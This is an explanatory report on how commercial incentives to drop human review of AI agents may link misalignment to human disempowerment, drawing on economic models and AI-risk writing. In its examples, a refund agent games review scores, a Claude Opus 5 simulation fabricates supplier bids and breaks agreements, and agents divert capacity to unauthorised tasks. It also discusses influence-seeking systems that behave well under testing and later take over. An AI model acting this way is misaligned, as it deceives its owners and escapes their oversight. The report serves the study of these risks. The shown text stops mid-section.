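# Commercial pressure to delegate to autonomous AI as a link between misalignment and human disempowerment

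## Two ways of losing control and the incentive said to join them

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, accounts or money, with little human direction. Companies and governments save wages and time when they let agents act without a person's approval. Research on AI risk has raised two concerns about this practice. The first is that agents may pursue something other than what their owners want, and that each new permission gives them more money and machinery to do it with. The second is that people will lose influence over the economy and the state once their labour and approval are no longer needed, even if the agents behave well. Some researchers trace both concerns to the same spread of AI through the economy. If they are right, a rule that slows delegation to agents might reduce both dangers.

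An online shop might let its AI customer-service agent grant refunds, within tight limits at first. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for office agents, includes such a policy, under which the agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs the finance department's approval for a larger refund. Approvals take up staff time and keep customers waiting, so the shop raises the limit and eventually drops it. Companies can already buy software for this. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records without human intervention. A year later, PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three more capabilities for AWS's customer-service agents. When the refunds go well, the shop also lets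 its agent compare suppliers' bids, negotiate prices and place orders.

An agent may pursue the wrong goal. Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. TinyFish gives a fuller version, in which a customer who had received a refund left a good review, and the agent, built to satisfy customers, began granting refunds freely to collect more good reviews. Review scores rose, so the firm's monitoring showed no problem while it lost money. The story is second-hand and the losses were presumably modest. An agent that also deals with suppliers can cause more kinds of harm. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covered a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 ran a vending-machine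 business for a simulated year. It finished with a record average balance of $11,182 after fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

Now suppose that the shop's agent does exactly what the shop wants. Customers get the refunds they are due and the suppliers are well chosen. After a few years, the shop employs nobody who decides on refunds or knows the suppliers. The owner can still sign things, but has no independent view of what to sign. The clerks and buyers who might have objected to a policy, or threatened to leave over it, have gone. Some researchers treat a company that runs itself as a goal. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCorp*, call it the "last mile toward enterprise AGI", and built a simulated online retailer in which agents with standing roles make the strategic decisions. A real company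 of this sort would be an automated firm, meaning one that needs no human labour to operate or manage it.

### The terms

Delegation means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that people do not approve one by one. The shop began delegating the day it allowed small credits, and after that it only delegated more. The opposite arrangement is human review, in which a person checks an output or action before or after it takes effect and can stop or undo it. How much a firm delegates is a poor guide to how good the system is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may hold broad permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks, while a very capable one may work under close supervision.

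Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, gave the usual definition of alignment in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), saying that a system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An agent that hands out refunds to collect reviews is misaligned, while one that misreads a receipt has made a mistake. Whose wishes count is not fully settled. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) compares a system's goals with those of its designers, whereas the shop would care about its own goals, and its customers about theirs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares the situation to the principal-agent problem in economics, where someone who acts on another's behalf puts their own motives first and withholds information. According to the paper,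 most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, though they can still go wrong through faulty alignment.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the task was meant to involve. The refund agent did not seek power, since it gave its firm's money away and kept none. There is reason to expect some systems to seek power, because money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this argument only conditionally. In their view, whether a system seeks power depends on its objective and constraints, and it does not follow that every capable system must. Takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humans against their will.

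In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without a seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues distinguish two forms in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In the relative form, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy in an economy that looks wealthy. Both differ from power concentration, where a few humans gain control at the expense of the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies situational disempowerment, which is smaller in scale and can happen to one person in one conversation, for instance when a user comes away from an AI assistant with a distorted picture of reality. It describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

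Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic mechanism for restoring that influence. This could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. A temporary handover, such as a patient's under anaesthetic, does not meet the definition, and neither does dependence or a limited interruption of control. In the path they sketch, people transfer important authority, their agency erodes, and they finally lose the means of restoring it.

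They use two quantities to keep the present state apart from the prospects. The first, *H*, runs from 0 (people have no meaningful influence) to 1 (they have strong influence). The second is a conditional probability,

*Q* = P(no permanent loss of agency | *F*),

where *F* is the process under study, such as a decade of growing delegation. A low *H* describes how little influence people have at some moment. A low *Q* means that an assessor thinks permanent loss likely. Neither proves that the loss is permanent, which takes a separate argument about why people could not reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for *H*, so nobody can yet read it off a chart, but the distinction is useful when applied to the shop. If the owner can dismiss the agent next month, hire two buyers and carry on, *H* inside the shop is low and the way back is open. It narrows if no experienced buyers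 are left to hire, or if every rival's agent buys so cheaply that a shop with human buyers goes bankrupt.

Christiano gave Filan two similar reasons why delegated work may be hard to take back, only the second of which involves the AI systems resisting. First, people may have no comparably efficient alternative to delegate to, which makes opting out a coordination problem. Second, by the time they realise things are going badly, the AI systems may control the means by which people would have chosen someone else.

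### Where the idea of a joint cause came from

The best-known early version is Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It describes a slow failure and a sudden one, rather than one malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

The slow failure comes from pursuing what is easy to measure. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper with increasing real control over resources. Companies, police forces and legislatures already tend to pursue the more measurable goal, and AI would strengthen that tendency. For a while people notice the gap between the measures and the real goals, and they correct the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to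 correct by reasoning, and the corrections also have to be found by trial and error against some measurable target. There may be no particular moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a time. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily.

The sudden failure comes from selection. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well is how it gains influence, and testing whether systems seem well-behaved selects for seeming well-behaved. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training proceeds by small changes, so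 a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. If influence-seeking systems do arise, they spend the early years making themselves useful. They change course when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. The failure could also be quiet, with military leaders issuing an order and finding that nothing happens.

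In Clarke's short summary of the essay, both failures start the same way. Society deploys agentic systems ever more widely in law enforcement, manufacturing and the running of companies, life improves, and then things go badly in one of two ways or, more likely, in a combination. Christiano writes that the slow failure can lead to the sudden one, and that there is no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing it. Andrew Critch's later "production web" story extends the picture to automated companies that trade with each other. In the 2021 interview, Christiano treated the human response as deciding which ending occurs. By default, he said, the world drifts, and people resemble a rich man whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything. If people pushed back hard, he expected something closer to violent conflict, with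 AI systems by then running most of the militaries that matter.

The essay mostly assumes that people will deploy AI widely and says little about why. Kulveit and colleagues explain why they would. Their argument has six claims and is meant to work without the essay's influence-seeking systems or any coordinated power-seeking by AI.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems at present give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
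2. Two things keep them in line: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when economic power buys favourable regulation, which then brings more economic power.
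6. If several systems drift together, people probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit control is the influence people have because others need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A strike involves both, since workers call it deliberately but it only hurts an employer who needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper notes that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and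 that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. It also cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for societies as well as for AI systems. An economy can be misaligned in their sense even if every AI in it follows instructions, though whether that combination could disempower people is disputed. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, later connected the two worries differently, suspecting that people would lose their agency chiefly by losing track of millions of interacting AI agents. This is only one person's opinion, but it treats loss of control over agents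 as a cause of the loss of human influence.

### The claim as a chain

Put together, these arguments make a chain that divides after its first link:

- Acting without human approval is cheaper or faster, so firms and governments delegate.
- Delegation puts misaligned agents in charge of more resources, which makes takeover easier.
- Delegation also makes workers, officials and citizens less necessary, which leads to gradual disempowerment.

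Cheaper AI does not by itself lead to delegation, because the shop could let its agent prepare every refund, keep one clerk to approve them, and still save most of the labour. The shop would have a commercial reason to remove the clerk only if the approvals cost it more than they were worth. It would count the losses it bears but leave out external costs, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. Removing the clerk also depends on laws, insurers and customers not requiring one. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give up strict human oversight, because those that keep it would fall behind those that don't. This would happen only if the savings were large enough, and the errors rare enough or slow enough to appear, for the less careful company to win.

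For a takeover, some agents must also be misaligned in ways that training and testing did not catch, and the misalignment must push them towards gaining or keeping resources. The refund agent would not meet these conditions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a similar case, in which an agent divides a firm's AI capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task and values both the firm's expected profit and its score on that task. In the model, competitive prices restrain the diversion, but the prospect of an economy-wide loss makes useful work less rewarding for the agent and so helps the diversion persist. For diverted capacity to lead to takeover, enough systems must fail or act together that people cannot recover, and the access that firms granted must contribute to the result. Christiano concedes that wide deployment becomes less likely the faster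 AI progresses, and that with very fast progress the same problems would play out inside a single AI laboratory. In that case, delegation by businesses such as the shop would have little to do with the takeover.

The disempowerment branch holds only if people who are no longer needed lose influence. Wiblin raised the objection that if humans own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and end up richer and more powerful than before. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small share forever. The branch therefore requires ownership, redistribution and the vote to be too weak to replace the influence that came from being needed. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition,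 it also requires people to lose the means of reversing their disempowerment, such as fallback skill, the ability to do or correct the work themselves when the AI fails.

The claim that the two dangers share a cause is stronger than the claim that both exist. For it to hold, delegation must raise both risks, so that slowing it, with everything else unchanged, would lower both. The savings from removing human approval must also explain a good part of the delegation that matters. Both dangers could be real without this link. Takeover could come from one laboratory before most firms had delegated anything, and people could lose their influence to AI that only gave advice. In those cases, a rule about who approves refunds and suppliers would not prevent either danger.

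## When it pays a firm to remove the human, and what competition adds

Suppose that the shop's agent now places orders with suppliers and a clerk approves each order. Whether the shop gains from keeping the clerk depends on how often the agent errs (*e*), the chance that the clerk catches an error (*p*), the loss that an error causes the shop (*L*) and the cost of one review (*c*). Human review pays when

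*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

This is the review condition. The left side is the loss that an average review prevents.

Suppose a review costs $5, the clerk catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the shop $2,000. If the agent gets 1% of orders wrong, the average review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $12, so the shop keeps the clerk. If a better model then cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the average review saves only $2.40, and the shop stops the reviews. Reviews cost more than they save once the error rate falls below about 0.42%.

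Suppose that each error also costs outsiders $8,000, perhaps because the agent bought unsafe chargers. At the 0.2% error rate, a $5 review prevents $12 of harm in total, so it is still worth its cost to society. Dropping reviews on 100,000 orders saves the shop $500,000, but the shop pays $240,000 for the 120 errors that the clerk would have caught. It gains $260,000 overall, while outsiders lose $960,000. Dropping reviews benefits the shop but harms society at any error rate between about 0.08% and 0.42%. Liability can narrow this range by making the shop bear more of the loss.

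*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. No single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors in some fields cost more than in others. A firm that follows the rule would therefore remove human review field by field, starting with the fields where errors cost least.

The shop would also need to know the AI's error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a similar threshold in minutes. If a checker needs five minutes on average to find a defect and ten to repair it, and a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident that a model is that good, a firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects. By the same method, the shop would need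 about 720 orders without an error to justify dropping the clerk if it counted only its own losses, and about 3,600 if it also counted the harm to outsiders. A firm in a hurry may settle for less evidence. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs written by another AI. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The reviewer was a model working from costs stated in its prompt, so the result may not carry over to people.

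In Lijo's model, as AI improves, a sensible worker spends less time checking its output, so the work gets done faster but the same share of defects slips through. Quality improves only when the AI is so good that the worker stops checking altogether.

A firm can also review only a sample of the AI's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If errors feed into later unreviewed actions, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the paper's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the firm reviews about a fifth of the actions and delegates the rest.

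The cost of checking varies greatly with the kind of work. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, a tool that extracts fields from documents can pay for itself even if people check every output, because checking is much cheaper than extracting. In work that depends on judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so full review uses up the saving. The firm then has to do without the AI or use it with less review.

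Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". In their model, verification costs more when mistakes take longer to appear, and less when reviewers are more experienced. A firm may rationally skip verification if it costs more than the firm's own expected loss, which leaves everyone else to bear the remaining risk. The model takes wages and verification budgets as given. It can explain why a firm would deploy unverified AI, but it doesn't estimate how many firms would.

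The review condition also treats *p* and *c* as fixed, although reviewers who hardly ever see an error may need extra pay to stay attentive. And because it uses averages, it ignores whether errors happen together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents' errors are more correlated than people's. A hundred copies of a faulty agent could place the same bad order in one afternoon, and a shop that could absorb those losses over ten years might not survive them in a day. This risk is a reason to keep more review than the condition implies.

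The condition also leaves out speed, which works in the other direction. If a review delays an order by *t* hours and each hour costs the shop *v*, review pays only when

*e* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *v* × *t*.

At the original 1% error rate, the clerk was worth $7 an order after the cost of the review. A four-hour wait at $2 an hour costs $8, so the shop would now remove the clerk even though the agent has not improved.

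### What rivals change

How much a firm loses by waiting depends on how quickly its rivals respond. While every shop takes four hours to approve an order, a supplier with a good offer can't get a faster answer elsewhere. Once one shop answers in seconds, the others start losing offers to it. Society loses little when a supplier sells to one shop instead of another, but the slower shop loses the whole deal. Competition can therefore make a firm lose much more from review than society does.

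In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to lead firms to replace human managers too, even though no one intends to give up authority. Once AI-run operations set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives to adopt AI, each of which affects part of the review condition. One is competitive pressure, the effect just described. They extend it to investment, supply chains and resource allocation, where they expect AI to make better decisions as well as faster ones.

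They call the next incentive "scalability asymmetries". A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas an employee needs years of training. If the shop's orders grow tenfold, it can run more copies of the agent the same day, but if it relied on people it would have to find nine more clerks. Investors may then prefer firms that can grow without hiring.

Governance gaps are differences in how the law treats people and machines. Employers pay social security contributions for their staff and must follow rules on wages and safety, but few equivalent costs apply to AI, which makes a human clerk more expensive relative to an AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum", a description that is more accurate for an online shop than for a heavily regulated business such as a bank.

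The last incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can take effect before the AI is good enough to do the work. People who expect AI to take over purchasing have little reason to train as buyers, and firms have little reason to train them. Skilled reviewers then become scarce, so reviews cost more or catch less, which strengthens the case for dropping human review.

These arguments are about incentives, and neither paper measures how strong those incentives are. Competition can also give firms a reason to keep human review. A shop that drops its clerk at a 1% error rate when delays cost nothing loses $7 on every order, and more careful rivals should beat it. This pressure is weak when errors take years to appear, and absent when outsiders bear the losses.

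### A race that every firm can foresee

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models whether the firms in an industry would stop automating in time if automation eventually hurt them all. In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Every automated task replaces one worker and saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each additional task is harder to automate than the one before, and the integration friction *k* sets how quickly the difficulty grows.

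The workers who lose their jobs spend less. For each automated task, the industry loses

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

in sales, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product, and η is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace. The firm that automated the task keeps all of *s*, but the lost sales are spread evenly over the industry, so it bears only ℓ/*N*. It goes on automating until the friction uses up the rest of its gain. Firms that decided jointly would count the whole of ℓ. This gives:

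- automation in competition: (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*
- automation that maximises joint profit: (*s* − ℓ)/*k*
- the gap between them: ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1, the saving *s* is 0.7 and the lost demand ℓ is 0.35. Ten competing firms would each automate 66.5% of their tasks, although their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

Foresight does not help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. The table uses the model's profit formula to show one firm's change in profit per task in this example, as a fraction of a wage, compared with a world where nobody automates.

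| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| Firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

Raising automation from 35% to 66.5% earns the firm an extra 0.05 in either column. When all ten firms do this, their profit falls from 0.061 to 0.012. A firm that holds back alone does worse than it would have without AI. Workers lose too, so the excess automation wastes value rather than transferring it from labour to capital.

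In the model, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly grows with the number of competitors, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would stop at the joint optimum. Better AI widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals, but they all do this, so none of them gains customers.

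Several policies fail to close the gap. A universal basic income raises spending by a fixed amount, which increases profits but doesn't change the gain from automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of profit whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Sharing profits with workers returns some of the lost spending, but in the example even giving them all the profits would lower automation only to about 64%. Letting the owners keep the profits would have the same effect if they spent half of them on the industry's product. Retraining closes the gap only if displaced workers earn as much as before. If they earned more, firms would automate too little. A voluntary agreement would have to include every firm, and each would gain by breaking it. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task, equal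 to the loss that automating the task causes rivals, removes the whole gap.

These conclusions apply to one market failure in a model with one industry and one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain when AI raises output and prices fall. They also say that the clearest sign of the trap, profits falling during mass layoffs, would appear only if workers were displaced faster and in larger numbers than they had been at the time of writing.

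The shared loss in this model is consumer demand, not control. The AI does every task as intended, and nobody reviews its work. The model explains how competition can lead firms to remove more workers than they would jointly choose, which bears on gradual disempowerment. It contains no misaligned agents, so it does not include a route to takeover.

### Firms that do better with people

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same link between wages and demand but reaches a less fatalistic result. The firms it considers are local law practices, accountants and design studios that already use AI. Each can keep a full team to work with the AI or let the AI take over much of the team's work. Clients pay more for the team's service, so a firm that keeps its team also keeps a larger share of each dollar of sales. But it owes salaries even when business is slow, whereas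 an automated firm pays its AI supplier mostly by the job.

Which choice pays depends on the size of the market, and that depends on what the other firms choose. Suppose that a full team costs 100. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales and an automated firm keeps 60, but automation saves 57 in salaries. Clients from outside the region spend 250 on each firm's services, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. (These numbers are invented to fit the model's equations.)

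If every firm keeps its team, sales are 300 per firm. Each firm earns 140 and would earn 137 if it alone automated, so none automates. If every firm automates, sales fall to 271.5 per firm. Each firm earns about 120 and would earn only 117 if it alone rebuilt its team. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns more when all keep their teams.

Firms in this position have a coordination problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms automate regardless of what they expect others to do, whereas firms in Banerjee and Wang's model may keep their teams if they expect others to do the same. In the version of that model where firms reorganise at different times, the same starting workforce can lead to recovery or collapse, depending on whether firms expect demand to grow or shrink. The remedy also differs, in that a payment from automated firms to those with teams can support the recovery and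 is needed only until the teams are back, because the good outcome then sustains itself.

With the numbers above, both outcomes are possible only if automation replaces between about 55% and 60% of the team, though other numbers would widen or narrow that range. Below it every firm keeps its people, and above it every firm automates. When AI that works without a team improves, having a team also becomes less of an advantage. This can lead firms to automate even while the outcome in which they keep their teams is still possible and more profitable.

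The result also depends on the assumption that people bring in higher margins. Banerjee and Wang cite field experiments in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist stayed involved. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) reports earlier findings from a helpline whose clients increasingly suspected they were talking to an AI. Of those who did, 21.5% said they wanted a human, so a helpline that automated fully might lose some of the people it exists to serve. But they were a minority even of the clients who suspected an AI, and one would expect a human presence to matter more on a helpline than in ordering chargers.

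Customers' preference for human workers is more likely to preserve those workers' jobs than their authority over decisions. A law firm might keep its lawyers because clients like to meet them, but let the AI decide what advice they give. The firm would keep human review as well only if clients paid for the checking itself or if errors cost the firm enough to satisfy the review condition.

### When the shared loss is a risk

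Suppose each delegated task slightly raises the chance that misaligned agents cause irreparable damage. Multiplying that increase by the size of the damage gives the expected loss per task, which serves as ℓ here. Each firm receives the full saving from delegating but bears only a small fraction of the added risk, so it has a reason to delegate too much even if its managers fully understand the danger. Policies that only raise or lower the firm's profits do not remove that reason.

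In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist stops at the joint optimum because it bears all of its industry's lost sales. But if its agents endanger the whole population, it bears only its own part of the harm, so a world with fewer firms could still delegate too much. The size of this harm is also far less certain, because firms can observe falling sales, but nobody has measured how much one more unreviewed supplier order adds to the risk of losing control. If delegating ordinary office work adds almost no risk, then firms' disregard for the harm to others causes almost no excess delegation.

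In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people who let AI do their thinking add to systemic risk, reduce society's ability to check AI output, and raise the standard of output that everyone else has to match. All of them would prefer a world with less AI use, but anyone who cut back alone would fall behind. The pressure to match the higher standard would push adoption too high even if AI posed no danger.

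*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* comes closest to this report's subject because the shared loss it models is a risk created by misaligned agents. An event that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely as the agents divert more computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. Investors consider their exposure to this event when they decide how much AI to install, but they ignore their own effect on its probability because each is too small to change it noticeably. In a numerical example with one industry, they install about 16% more capacity than would be best for people.

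The model can also have several outcomes, as Banerjee and Wang's does. With one set of parameters, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect and therefore how great a risk of the common loss they expect.

The shared risk also does not always mean that there is too much AI. In an example with two industries, more AI capacity in one makes the other's product relatively scarce. The higher price draws the second industry's agents back to useful work, and total diversion falls. To gauge likely magnitudes, the paper's author, Gabor Pinter, asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central values gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion "for now", but their adverse scenarios allowed much larger losses. These values are guesses by AI models about systems like themselves, so they are weak evidence of the actual magnitudes.

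In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, which makes agents less inclined to divert capacity. When all firms verify more, their competition for workers raises wages. This makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit, so extra verification does not always leave people better off. People can benefit, however, if all firms together shift a small amount of spending from new AI capacity to verification.

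## Why human review gets more expensive as AI improves

The shop cannot pay the clerk directly for reading each order, because it sees only whether the clerk approved the order, not whether the clerk read it. Reading takes effort, and the clerk has little reason to make that effort when the AI agent is nearly always right. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, describes how a firm must pay more to keep a human reviewer alert as the AI becomes more reliable.

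Suppose that the shop pays the clerk a bonus for every order that turns out to be right. A clerk who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the agent made no error. Checking changes the outcome only when the agent errs and the clerk notices, which happens with probability *e* × *p*. If the effort of checking one order is worth *f* to the clerk, then the clerk checks only if

bonus ≥ *f* / (*e* × *p*).

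The table assumes that checking takes $2 worth of effort and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 0.5. The last column shows what the check saves the shop if an error costs it $2,000.

| Agent's error rate | Bonus per correct order | Average pay per order | Loss prevented per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $38 | $100 |
| 1% | $400 | $398 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $3,998 | $1 |

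The pay is so high because the clerk collects the bonus on nearly every order, including those the agent would have got right without review. If the shop could observe effort and pay $2 for it directly, review would be worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.2%. With the accuracy bonus, review is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 6%.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research for managers, lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It might adopt AI more slowly, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Only letting the AI work alone increases delegation, so the paradox does not always lead firms to delegate more.

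### Whether better pay schemes escape the problem

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*e*, even with random spot checks. Pay must also grow without limit as *e* approaches zero under any rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, including rules that set accuracy targets or compare reviewers. Under these more flexible rules, however, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*e* if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*e* grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The figures in the table therefore apply to a simple bonus and may greatly overstate the cost of a better-designed scheme.

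For example, a shop that can count errors afterwards could pay by the batch. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who reads nothing lets through about 1,000 errors in 100,000 orders, while one who checks everything lets through about 500. The shop could offer slightly more than $2 an order if the count stays near 500. Yin and colleagues' proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, but this shop sets its target for the rate it faces. The scheme eventually fails as errors become rarer, because a batch of the same size then contains too few errors to show whether a low count is due to careful checking or luck.

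The proofs also assume that pay never falls below zero, which rules out fines. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who earned $4 an order and paid back $400 for each missed error would have the same reason to check as under the bonus, and would cost the shop only $2 an order on average. At 0.1% the fine would have to be $4,000, and few clerks would take the job.

Another option is to reward corrections instead of accuracy. Paying $400 for each real error caught also costs about $2 an order at a 1% error rate. At 0.1%, the reward would have to be $4,000 to keep the average payment per order the same. A diligent clerk would earn it only about once in 2,000 orders, which would make it hard to stay motivated.

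Yin and colleagues propose making such rewards regular. The firm plants errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pays a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. If the shop plants errors in 5% of orders, a bonus of $80 is enough, since 0.05 × 0.5 × $80 = $2. The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. The shop must pay for making the planted orders and for the time spent on them, but these costs do not rise sharply as the AI improves. Planted errors might also give reviewers some of the practice that, according to *The Institutional Window* (2026), they lose as AI becomes more reliable.

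The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors without effort, because they would then check those and approve the rest without looking. The firm can reduce this risk by reusing mistakes the AI really made, but it needs a stock of them, and a better AI adds to the stock more slowly. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, where it cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. But the reviewers were simulations that responded to pay much as the theory predicts, so the tests are weak evidence of how real clerks would behave.

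### How people respond to AI advice

Experiments with people show that pay does affect how readily they defer to AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person accepts the AI's answer if

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

Here *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort is equivalent to losing 1p. Someone who would be right 90% of the time will then accept the answer of an AI that is right 74% of the time. This person knows the odds and reasons correctly, since the extra accuracy would earn only 0.96p on average, which is less than the 1p of effort.

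Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with the help of an AI that displayed its confidence. On ten images people and the AI did about equally well, on ten the AI did better, and on ten people did better. The participants had five minutes, so they could not think hard about everything. Each belonged to one of three groups, all with the same maximum pay of £1.80:

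- The baseline group earned 6p for every right answer, whether or not they had relied on the AI.
- The flat-bonus group earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they had chosen to work it out themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group also earned 3p for a right answer, but the bonus for working it out was 6p and applied only where the AI's confidence was low.

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. The flat bonus led some people to chase the extra money and become less accurate. A firm that rewards its reviewers whenever they disagree with the AI, or work without it, could make its decisions worse.

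This evidence concerns over-reliance in general more than the contracting paradox. People outperformed the AI on a third of the images, and they could tell from its confidence where their effort was most useful. The shop's clerk faces one error in hundreds of orders and may have no such hint. Reviewers may also be wrong about how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgements help determine whether a better AI improves joint performance. It also cites a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

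### Work that is cheap to automate and expensive to check

The contracting paradox makes the same check more expensive as errors become rarer. Catalini and colleagues describe a separate problem, which is that AI progress extends automation to tasks that were always expensive to check. Their core model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and gives each task *i* two costs:

- cost to automate: *i*/*K*
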